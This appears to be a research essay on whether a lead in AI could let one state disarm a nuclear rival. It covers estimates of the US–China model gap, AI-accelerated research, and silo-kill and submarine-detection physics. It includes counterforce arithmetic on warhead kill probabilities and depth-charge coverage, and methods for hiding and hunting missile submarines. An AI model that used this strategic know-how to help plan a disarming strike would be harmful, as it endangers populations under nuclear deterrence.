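d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

*A* is how efficiently AI uses its chips, *C* is the stock of chips and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 because twice as many researchers working at once usually get less than twice as much done. The exponent *β* is greater than zero to account for ideas becoming harder to find. *A* appears on both sides because more efficient AI lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips.

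If *λ* is greater than *β*, each improvement speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it, so progress becomes faster than exponential and a head start grows in value. If *β* is greater, progress is slower than exponential, and the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the laggard's shrinks towards one.

The number of chips affects the lead in either case. If *λ* is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, and the laggard has a tenth of the leader's chips, the laggard improves about 3.2 times more slowly at any given level of efficiency. If the leader takes one year to reach some higher level, and the laggard starts from the same point six months later, the laggard reaches that level about 3.7 years after the leader started. The lead therefore grows from six months to about two years and eight months.

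That calculation assumes the laggard has to discover everything for itself, so the leader must keep its methods secret. AI laboratories used to publish most of their breakthroughs. Aschenbrenner expects those that stop to pull well ahead of foreign competitors, provided they can prevent leaks. A laboratory that uses its best model only for its own research gives its rivals even less to learn from.

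### How a lead closes

Ord doubts that progress can keep accelerating for long, because each round of AI improvement takes a certain minimum time. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but designing a better training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines would take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement probably run out early if nothing else changes.

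He thinks it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over more of the research, continue for a time at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off. Chips, neural network design or training data might set the limit, which could be far below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

If AI progress climbs steeply and then levels off, a laggard six months behind reaches the plateau six months after the leader, and most of the gap in ability disappears. The leader would have its greatest advantage during the steep climb, and would have to turn it into something lasting, such as weapons in the field, before the laggard caught up. A laggard with far fewer chips might get stuck at a lower level, though its best models could still be good enough for many military tasks.

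The laggard can also copy the leader through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce that output from scratch. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found Chinese developers using increasingly sophisticated distillation to make up for American limits on chip sales (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

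Theft could close the gap faster still. Aschenbrenner warns that because a trained model is a file, a state that stole it would catch up with the company that made it. He also thinks that stolen research methods could be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times as many chips. He is most worried about a theft just before AI takes over AI research, because the American lead in human researchers would then no longer matter. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the American company's best model in early 2027. Some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues survey believe that espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

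Aschenbrenner concludes that American laboratories need far better security. But his warnings also weaken the case for relying on a lead of months, since a thief could erase that lead in a day and the leading state might not find out until later. A government planning a disarming strike would have to be sure that no such theft had occurred.

### AI leads in late 2026

Most published estimates measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for 3 December 2026, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model available to the public had since reached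 368.

The research group Epoch AI makes the same kind of comparison with its own index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) covers only hacking skills, as does the work of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 against American models on nine sets of problems in five fields. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, *New York Times*, 2026) reports what Western experts generally believe about the two countries.

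| Who is behind | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, by length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Open-weight models in hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models in hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
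| China's best models, September 2026 | around 6 months | Volz and Metz |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4, May 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's published models are no further behind on a given test than open-weight models as a whole. On Raschka's index, that gap is at most three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Any other state with enough chips can download the Chinese model Kimi, which matters for Russia. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing their best work, a country with no significant AI industry can stay within a few months of the best public models.

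The shortest estimates probably understate how far behind the laggard is. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of test problems, open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on hidden ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, and it may then do less well on new ones. CAISI included two hidden sets of problems in its tests, which may help explain why its figure is higher than most. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, open-weight models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

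A small difference in test scores can correspond to a lag of many months. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models. That figure compares the models' capabilities, but it does not measure how long China would need to close the gap or how useful the last few points would be to a navy.

The gap appears to be narrowing. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking. By Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, though Mozilla also finds that each new round of closed releases widens the gap again.

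American restrictions could reverse this. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases but expects to need at least 12 if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

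None of these estimates covers models that companies have built but not released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, the true American lead could be six months longer than the estimate in the table. If a Chinese company or military laboratory does the same, the American lead would be shorter. Unreleased models are also the ones a government would be most likely to use for secret weapons research, so the estimates leave out the models most relevant to this question.

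The estimates also leave out computing power. Volz and Metz call chips the one undeniable American advantage, and Caixin Global puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion. By the formula above, a tenfold difference in chips could stretch a lag of a few months into years, but only once AI was doing most of the research.

### How much has AI sped up research so far?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is far from independent, but the upward trend is hard to dismiss.

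A month later, Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In a late November interview, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior figure at the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

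Some simple arithmetic makes the two reports easier to reconcile. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. The whole job then goes at most

1 / (1 − *f*)

times faster. With *f* at 26 per cent, that is a speed-up of 1.35. Anthropic's real figure could be higher, because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or lower, because AI does not work instantly and often has to wait for chips. Either way, AI can lead a quarter of a company's research without making progress much faster overall.

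Outside measurements show no clear acceleration either. Epoch AI reports that its index of the best models has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Ord cautions against reading too much into such lines, because their shape depends on the scale. Chess programs improve in a roughly straight line on the usual rating scale, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. He also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a coming explosion, because later progress depends on returns that nobody has measured yet.

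For 2026, *k* is probably closer to one than to ten. Even if AI had doubled the pace of all research, which neither company reported, an eight-month lead would be worth at most 16 months of ordinary work. The argument for short leads therefore depends on a future speed-up. That could come quickly, as the jump in Anthropic's estimate from February to August suggests, but the larger the speed-up, the less of the work can stay at its old pace. For a tenfold speed-up, the limit is 10 per cent. For the 50-fold speed-up that would turn six months into a Gulf War gap, it is 2 per cent, which in weapons research would have to include every sea trial and flight test.

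## Which parts of the contest turn on having the better AI, and which on physics?

An AI lead helps only with problems that better thinking can solve. Some parts of a disarming strike depend on relative capability, the gap between the two sides' AI, while others depend only on absolute capability, so a wider gap may make no difference to them.

The size of the AI lead matters a great deal in predicting where a rival's submarine will patrol. Suppose the laggard's navy has ten patrol areas and its captains choose among them partly by habit. An AI that had learned those habits might guess the right area six times in ten, compared with one in ten by chance. But the laggard can use its own AI to find the habits in the same records, then tell its captains to break them. The leader can then exploit only the patterns that its AI detects and the laggard's misses.

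But the captains could each roll a ten-sided die to choose among ten areas. Even the best possible AI would then have a one in ten chance of guessing a given boat's area, and a one in 1,000 chance of guessing the areas of three boats at once. This works only if the areas are about equally good. If ice or shallow water rules out seven of them, the leader's chance of guessing one boat's area rises to one in three.

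Noise sets another limit on AI. A recording from an underwater microphone holds a fixed amount of information about whether a submarine passed, and no analysis can extract more. If today's AI misses most of that information, a better one will find more submarines. If today's AI already extracts nearly all of it, the leader needs better microphones, or more of them, to find more.

### Silo hardness and missile accuracy

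Destroying a silo is mostly a matter of physics. Planners describe a missile's accuracy by its typical miss distance, or circular error probable (CEP), which is the radius within which half of its warheads land. The lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the target. If the warhead works, its chance of destroying the silo is

1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²).

The formula assumes that misses follow a bell curve around the aim point. When the lethal radius equals the typical miss, the exponent is one and the chance of destroying the target is 50 per cent. Because the ratio is squared, a modest change in either distance has a large effect.

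| Lethal radius | Typical miss | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 150 m | 50% |
| 150 m | 50 m | 99.8% |
| 75 m | 50 m | 79% |
| 75 m | 25 m | 99.8% |

In the third row, the laggard has hardened its silo enough to halve the lethal radius. This is expensive because pressure close to a nuclear explosion falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so the hardened silo must withstand about eight times the pressure. The leader cancels the improvement by halving the miss distance, as in the last row.

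Hardening worked well while missiles were less accurate. Leitenberg (2026) notes that an American missile of moderate accuracy might threaten a Soviet silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch (psi), but probably not one hardened to 2,000 psi. Missiles have since become accurate enough to threaten even harder silos. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, calculated that one Minuteman III warhead's chance of destroying a 3,000 psi silo rose from 54 per cent in 1985 to 74 per cent in 2017, because better guidance reportedly cut the missile's typical miss from 183 to 120 metres. For submarine missiles, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent with the larger of the two warheads they carry. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, International Security's summary of the same research, gives about 90 per cent rather than 80, probably because it assumes more reliable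 missiles.

The Minuteman figures fit the formula if the lethal radius is about 235 metres and one missile in five malfunctions. On those assumptions, a working missile now lands close enough to destroy its target 93 per cent of the time, up from 68 per cent. Perfect guidance, whether designed by people or AI, would raise the overall chance of destroying the target only from 74 to 80 per cent, because one missile in five would still malfunction.

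Lieber and Press think that modern missiles work more than 90 per cent of the time, and that if one fails soon after launch, crews can assign its target to another missile within minutes. Assuming this reliability and retargeting, they calculate that firing two submarine warheads at each of 200 silos would be expected to destroy them all. They stress that this result comes from a model, which leaves out bad intelligence and launch on warning.

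Clever ideas have mattered too. A newer fuse measures whether a warhead is about to fall short of its target or fly past it, and adjusts the height of the explosion to compensate. Postol (2017) points out that this makes the warhead much more likely to destroy a silo, even though the missile is no more accurate. Lieber and Press estimate that the fuse in effect tripled the number of American submarine warheads that can threaten hardened targets. They cite a 1984 patent for the idea, but the US Navy was not due to finish fitting the fuse to its submarine warheads until 2019. An AI might have had the idea sooner, but a shortage of ideas does not explain most of the 35 years between the patent and that date.

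The United States could threaten silos before modern AI existed, and the state with weaker AI cannot use it to do much to strengthen its silos. Its better options are to build more silos, launch its missiles before the incoming warheads land, or rely on mobile weapons.

### Deep bunkers

Rock protects much better than concrete. According to the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), most underground command complexes and missile tunnels lie less than 250 metres down, but a few are 500 or even 700 metres deep in solid granite or limestone. Asia Times reports that parts of a Chinese command complex, Beijing Military City, may be that deep. It cites the nuclear analyst James Acton's view that the complex would be hard to destroy even with nuclear weapons designed to burrow before exploding.

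AI cannot change how rock weakens a shock wave, but it could help the leader map a bunker and time several strikes on the same spot. Repeated strikes may matter more than planners once thought. The South China Morning Post describes a Chinese experiment in which a simulated tunnel almost collapsed after the equivalent of five burrowing nuclear weapons in a row. But the laggard can dig deeper without AI. According to The War Zone, a defence news site, the Pentagon considered a command centre in the early 1960s about 1,070 metres below Washington, meant to survive direct hits of hundreds of megatons, but never built it.

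Depth protects commanders better than it protects missiles. China's silos may be only about 25 metres deep, within reach of the largest American conventional bomb if a bomber could get there. A missile in a deep tunnel has to come out to fire, and a commander in a deep bunker needs a cable or antenna that reaches the surface. The state with the AI lead could attack the bunker's exits and communications instead of the bunker itself, and its better AI might help it find them.

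### When both sides improve

The laggard's AI will be improving too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked whether attack or defence benefits when both sides' capabilities grow in proportion. Their clearest case is the search for software flaws. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone has found. If a system has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, both at random, the attacker can expect to have

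*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

usable flaws. Neither side can find more than *N*.

The table applies this formula to a system with 100 flaws. The last column is for an attacker that can find twice as many flaws as the defender, up to all 100.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws, equal attacker | Usable flaws, attacker twice as capable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 25 | 19 | 38 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
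| 75 | 19 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Equal growth in both sides' ability to find flaws helps the attacker at first, because when each side has found only a few, the defender has rarely found the same ones as the attacker. Later it helps the defender, who by then has fixed nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. In their similar model of a ground invasion, growth in both armies at first lets the attacker mass troops against thinly held stretches of the front, but eventually the defender has enough troops to hold all of it.

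The last column shows that a lead gains the attacker less as the defender's AI improves. Doubling the attacker's capability gains it nine more flaws when the defender finds 10, but only one more when the defender finds 90. A laggard whose AI can find almost every flaw therefore loses little by being behind, which is the best theoretical reason to doubt that a lead over near-frontier AI would be worth much in hacking. However, the model assumes that no new flaws appear and that the defender fixes the old ones at once, and militaries are often slow to install fixes on their networks.

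The pattern carries over only partly to attacks on nuclear forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe give a set of conditions that together produce it, and one is that a single breakthrough achieves something worthwhile. A hacker can get into a system through one vulnerability, but a leader that has to find every missile truck achieves almost nothing by finding one, since the laggard needs only one of them to survive. The early phase that favours attack should therefore be much weaker for a disarming strike. It would be stronger for a leader trying only to limit damage, since each truck it destroyed would reduce the damage it could suffer.

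Another condition is that full protection at any one point stops an attack there, as fixing a software flaw does. Nuclear forces don't meet this condition, because no silo can withstand a direct hit and a hidden missile truck is safe only until someone finds it. Growth on both sides therefore may not make the lagging state safe.

With missile defence, the roles are reversed, because the laggard is firing the missiles and the leader is trying to stop them. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider missiles fired at a warship. If *A* missiles face *D* interceptors, each interceptor hits with probability *P*, and each missile that gets through strikes its target with probability *Q*, the expected number of hits is

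*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

If the defender has one interceptor per missile, with *P* at 80 per cent and *Q* at 100, then on average two of ten missiles will hit, and 200 of 1,000. The defender could avoid this increase only by launching enough interceptors to stop every missile, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Equal growth in missiles and interceptors therefore favours the side firing the missiles, which after a first strike is the laggard.

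### Defences that need no frontier AI

Many of the laggard's best defences are old and simple. It can choose patrol routes with dice, dig tunnels, build more launchers and decoys, keep computers off outside networks, and send orders in codes printed on paper. If these defences work against any AI, the size of the leader's lead hardly matters, and even a state with no AI industry can protect itself.

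Lieber and Press are more optimistic about the hunters' chances. States that hunt nuclear weapons tend to be richer than their targets, and a state that builds good sensors also learns how to hide from them. The target has to defeat every sensor aimed at it, including any it does not know about. Many defences also create new problems. A missile crew that stops using its radio is harder to locate but easier to cut off from its commanders. Trucks that avoid coastal roads, where offshore radar can see them, have a smaller area inland to hide in. Extra guards around a secret site may reveal that it is important.

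Hiding can also fail without the hider knowing. For several years the Soviet Union did not know how well the United States could track its missile submarines. It found out in the late 1960s, then took more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. A laggard with modern AI might respond faster, but it would still have to notice that its forces were being tracked.

A more radical objection is that a far more capable AI may find methods nobody has thought of, which a laggard cannot prepare for. This is a serious objection because every defence on the list answers a known threat, and it cannot be tested because nobody can say what the unknown method would be. It is weaker when the laggard is only months behind. The leader would still have to build and place equipment for a new method, often where the laggard can see it, and the laggard's AI will soon be good enough to have the same idea.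 The objection is much stronger if the laggard is many years behind or has stopped improving.

### Fearon's argument

James Fearon makes the fullest case that AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence, and he intends his argument to cover everything from current AI to superintelligence. His essay, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

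Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. An AI that made its owner richer or its army better would not change this unless it also made possible either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence.

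He then argues that even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics or predict the result of a coin that a general tosses in private. It could not forecast events that depend on a vast number of facts it cannot observe. It also could not instantly reorganise the factories and armies that would have to turn its designs into weapons, because that involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

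Several of these limits apply to a disarming strike. Thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles and crews have to go right, and nobody can test the whole operation. Fearon concludes that an AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. He draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer, and that the target can make the problem as hard as it likes by adding decoys.

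If the laggard still felt unsafe, Fearon thinks it would have plenty of other options. It could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed, in distant orbits or inside the leader's own territory, or move missile submarines into large lakes that the ships hunting them couldn't reach. He also expects any damage to the command network to be temporary.

Fearon allows one exception, an AI that could control people's minds, including those of a country's leaders. He has no answer to that, though he is "not sure nuclear is even a top-five problem in this event". *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a milder version more seriously, in which an AI might persuade leaders to accept a series of small losses, none of them worth a nuclear war. It predicts that this would work well against people with no AI of their own, but much less well against leaders whose own AI advisers check what they hear. Persuasion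 then depends on how good each side's AI is, and a laggard with near-frontier AI is much better placed than one without.

Fearon's strongest points are those about private randomness and untestable plans, because they hold however capable the leader's AI becomes. The argument from computing is weaker, because a problem that is too hard to solve exactly can still have good approximate solutions, which AI often finds. An approximation that located 95 per cent of the launchers could be very valuable to a leader that only wanted to limit damage.

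He also trusts some of the countermeasures too readily. He would counter hacking by disconnecting nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks, but Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached machines that had no internet connection. Another countermeasure, hiding bombs in a rival's cities, would leave the bombs hard to guard, and their discovery could start the war they were meant to prevent.

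The larger gap in Fearon's argument is that he shows a well-prepared state has many ways to keep its second strike, but not that it would adopt them soon enough. He says that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces that hadn't adapted, and that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation. China, with most of its warheads in storage, is not well prepared for a surprise attack today. Fearon's argument makes it doubtful that any lead would give lasting safety from retaliation, but it doesn't rule out a period in which the leading state's chances of disarming its rival were much better than before.

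Even a mistaken belief that such a period exists could be dangerous. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

### China and Russia

The value of an AI lead also depends on the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ranks China as the hardest nuclear power for the United States to overcome, ahead of Russia, although Russia has about seven times as many warheads. China could use its own AI to automate its factories, protect its leaders from manipulation and develop new weapons. Washington's doubts about a first strike would give China time to improve its forces, and the better forces would give it more time.

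The author gives Russia almost no chance of competing in AI unless another country supplies the models and computing power. Russia's arsenal would deter an attack for a while, but its economy and armed forces would fall further behind. The United States might then simply outlast it, as it outlasted the Soviet Union. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier still, because they have fewer warheads and depend more on trade with larger countries.

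The Soviet example does not quite support this. The Soviet Union collapsed with its nuclear forces intact, and Russia inherited them along with the ability to retaliate. Economic decline can bring down a government without disarming the country. Fearon's example of North Korea also suggests a state can stay poor for decades and still deter an invasion.

The essay probably also overstates how far behind Russia would be. Russia can download China's open-weight models, so its main shortages are chips and people who know how to use them. Many of its defences need neither, including its mobile launchers and a command bunker at Kosvinsky in the Urals. Parts of the bunker lie under about 300 metres of granite, according to The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker*. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

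Over the next year or two, Russia is probably harder to disarm than China, because it has far more weapons and many more of them are ready to fire. Over a decade, China could well become the harder one to disarm, because it is better able to notice a new threat and build something to counter it.

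## Could the leader find submarines and mobile launchers if the rival uses AI to hide them?

To destroy a submarine or a missile truck, the leader has to detect it, tell it apart from similar objects, and track it until a weapon arrives. Better AI can help at each step, but how much depends on how strong a signal the target gives off. A submarine 200 metres underwater gives off far less than a truck on an open road.

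### Listening for submarines

Navies hunt submarines mostly with passive sonar, a set of underwater microphones that picks up the noise of pumps, gears and propellers without revealing the listener's position. Its range depends heavily on how fast the submarine is moving. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick 2025), a study of how well missile submarines can survive, gives Chinese naval researchers' estimates of how far away American equipment could hear submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre gap between Japanese islands that leads to the Pacific.

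| Listening equipment | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones towed behind a ship | 1 to 6 km | 3 to 49 km |
| Long line of microphones on the seabed | 5 to 63 km | 50 to 90 km |

A missile submarine on patrol moves slowly, so the middle column matters most. Nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

Conditions in the water can affect submarine detection more than the equipment does. In the deep centre of the South China Sea, background noise varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. East of Hainan, where China bases submarines, a small change of direction can make a sound arrive 100 to 1,000 times weaker.

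Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. Substack essayist Govind Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at 50 to 100 kilometres. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searching ship can hear the echo, so its captain can avoid the ship.

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined technologies that might expose submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and that the gains would be gradual. A rough calculation shows why. Sound in open water weakens with about the square of the distance, so software must recognise a signal a quarter as strong to double the range. Even with this large improvement, the towed microphones would hear a slow submarine in the strait from no more than about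 12 kilometres away.

AI can also combine weak signals from many sensors. If the noise at each sensor is independent, averaging *N* recordings strengthens the signal relative to the noise by a factor of about the square root of *N*, so 100 microphones improve it about tenfold over one. In practice the gain is smaller, because many of the microphones pick up the same storm or passing tanker.

More sensitive software tends to produce more false alarms. Suppose the leader divides ten million square kilometres of ocean into one-kilometre squares and checks each of them every hour. If it wrongly reports a submarine only once in a million checks, it still gets 240 false contacts a day, while the rival may have fewer than ten boats at sea. A few false contacts in a row can look like a moving submarine. Stefanick points out that if false alarms are dense enough, tracking software loses its real targets,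 even with unlimited computing power. A better AI can reduce false alarms by learning to tell a whale from a submarine, but only if the recordings capture a difference between them.

### Magnetic sensors, radar and lasers

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a sensor on a low-flying aircraft can detect this distortion from about a kilometre away. In 2017, Chinese researchers estimated that an array of supercooled sensors could detect it from six kilometres. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so that would take 216 times the sensitivity. A more sensitive sensor also picks up more magnetic interference from solar storms and shipwrecks. AI could help to filter out that interference, but searchers with a detection range of six kilometres must already know roughly where to look.

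Satellites could in principle search a whole ocean without first knowing roughly where a submarine is. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes satellites with radar to spot the wakes of moving submarines and satellites with lasers to detect even stationary ones.

A submarine pushes water aside and leaves turbulence behind it. Radar can sometimes detect this disturbance where it reaches the surface, even through cloud and at night, but it is small. In *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Lisman (2019) gives the example of an American missile submarine that raises the surface above it by 1.6 centimetres when travelling 100 metres down at 10 metres per second. That speed is about 19 knots, much faster than a submarine trying to hide would go. The bulge grows roughly with the square of the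 speed, so at 5 knots it would be about a millimetre high, on a sea whose waves are often a metre or more.

A submarine's wake spreads out and can be easier to see than the bulge of water above the boat, but it fades when the boat goes slowly and deep. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites, the chance of detection dropped sharply for slow or deep submarines, in high winds, and when the radar's distance was large relative to its speed. He knows of no evidence that radar satellites can reliably find missile submarines on patrol. Pimpale accepts that depth and low speed help the submarine, and thinks wake radar threatens Russian and Chinese boats more than American ones because the Russian and Chinese boats patrol in shallower seas. Those seas are also full of ships, whose wakes can make a submarine's harder to pick out. The leader's attack submarines may have to move fast in shallow water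 to hunt there, so the laggard could use radar aircraft to find them.

Pimpale writes that lasers can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, which covers typical operating depths. Lisman gives the same figure and attributes it to a US Navy helicopter system that hunts for mines. The Navy bought that system to find floating mines and mines moored near the surface, so it is weak evidence that lasers can reach 200 metres, and no evidence of what a satellite could detect from hundreds of kilometres up. Pimpale also mentions in the Substack essay that China is developing a system to detect submarines at 500 metres. That depth is the goal of a research project called Guanlan, and Lisman reports doubts that lasers are powerful enough to reach it.

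The optics of seawater make 200 metres look optimistic almost everywhere. The share of laser light that survives the trip down to depth *d* and back is

e^(−2*kd*),

where *k* measures how strongly the water absorbs and scatters light. In the clearest ocean water *k* is about 0.02 per metre for blue light, so about one part in 3,000 survives a round trip to 200 metres. In murkier coastal water, with *k* at 0.1, the surviving share is about four parts in a billion billion. AI can sharpen a faint return, but it can't recover light that never came back. An American missile submarine can also dive below 240 metres.

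Finding submarines by laser is harder from orbit. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need a laser of about two kilowatts, firing 2,000 pulses a second, to hit a submarine with three pulses as it passed overhead. The beam would trace only a thin line across the sea. Even if the lines were 100 metres apart and the satellite could stay over the search area the whole time, it would take more than five months to cover ten million square kilometres. Thousands of satellites with many beams each could do it faster, and Pimpale expects AI to make satellites cheaper.

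Clouds would still block the light. Over the Taiwan Strait, they cover between half and nearly four-fifths of the sky, depending on the season. Pimpale suggests waiting for a clear day, but the leader needs clear sky above every submarine at once. If each of five submarines has a 35 per cent chance of clear sky on a given day, and the weather over each is independent, all five would be under clear sky about one day in 190.

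Pimpale's most speculative idea is to find submarines by detecting the neutrinos their reactors emit. These particles pass through any shielding, but almost all of them pass through detectors too. He is encouraged by a recent experiment that detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only three kilograms, but that detector was about 20 metres from the core of a power station. At 20 kilometres, the stream of neutrinos from the same reactor would be a million times weaker. He also hopes that certain quantum effects could make detectors vastly more sensitive, though nobody knows whether that is physically possible.

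### Following a submarine with drones

Satellites would catch only glimpses of a submarine, so Pimpale would rely on underwater drones to follow it. Today's drones cannot operate alone for long in a crowded or icy sea. A large AI lead could plausibly make a big difference here, because a drone that could avoid fishing nets, cope with currents and identify sounds on its own would be much better at hunting submarines.

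AI does less to extend the drones' battery life. Russia's Surrogat, a large underwater drone that can imitate a submarine, has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. At 5 knots, a drone with that range could follow a submarine for about six days, but patrols can last months. Pimpale suggests powering the drones with small nuclear reactors, which would take a year or more to develop.

Following a quiet submarine by sound is difficult in any case. A passive listener can tell the direction of a noise but not its distance, so a single drone has to move and compare bearings from different places. Stefanick concludes that the drone would need more speed, agility and endurance than the submarine, and would have to avoid being heard. Several drones could compare bearings with one another, but the signals they exchanged could expose them. He thinks drones are unlikely to be able to trail submarines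 reliably and covertly in the next decade or two.

The leader might instead try to attach a tracking device to a submarine's hull. To be useful from a distance, the device would have to send a strong signal, which the laggard could detect too. China already has the expertise to search hulls for such devices with underwater robots.

### After contact is lost

Once the leader loses contact, its last known position goes out of date quickly. After time *t*, a target moving at speed *v* may be anywhere in an area of up to

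π(*vt*)².

A submarine that travels at 5 knots for 24 hours after contact is lost could be anywhere in an area of about 45,000 square nautical miles, which is larger than England. Halving the time without contact cuts the area to a quarter. The table compares this area with the reach of a one-megaton nuclear depth charge, which by Pimpale's figure can destroy a submarine up to 2.25 miles away. The number of charges needed would be somewhat higher than the table shows, because the circles they cover would have to overlap to leave no gaps.

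| Time since last contact, at 5 knots | Possible area (square nautical miles) | Depth charges needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 79 | 7 |
| 12 hours | 11,300 | 940 |
| 24 hours | 45,200 | 3,800 |

So the leader can use a position that is an hour old, at some expense, but not one from yesterday.

It could try to find the boat again. A drone that moves at 10 knots and can hear a submarine three nautical miles away on either side sweeps 60 square nautical miles an hour, so it would need a month to cover the area in the bottom row. Meanwhile the submarine may slip into water that the drone has already searched. In the simplest model of a random search, the chance of finding it is

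1 − e^(−*x*),

where *x* is the time spent searching divided by the time that one complete sweep would take. A 95 per cent chance requires three times as long as a complete sweep, and a 99 per cent chance 4.6 times as long. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all of ten boats, the leader would have to search for each one for 5.3 times as long.

Better AI can shorten *t* by picking up a faint signal sooner and by cutting the delay between a detection and an order to fire. It can also predict which part of the circle the captain is likely to choose. It can't change how long the weapon takes to arrive. The captain controls the boat's speed, *v*, and doubling it quadruples the area of the circle but makes the boat much louder.

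Coastlines help the searcher by limiting how far the search area can grow. The Yellow Sea covers roughly 110,000 square nautical miles, and a submarine confined to it could be anywhere in that area about a day and a half after it was last located.

### How the laggard can protect its submarines

Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to home, in waters called bastions that their own aircraft, ships and sensors defend. The United States hides its submarines in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. If China were the leader, it would need a search system that spanned the Atlantic and the Pacific. An American search would cover a far smaller area, but the bastions' defences might destroy the submarines and drones that carried it out.

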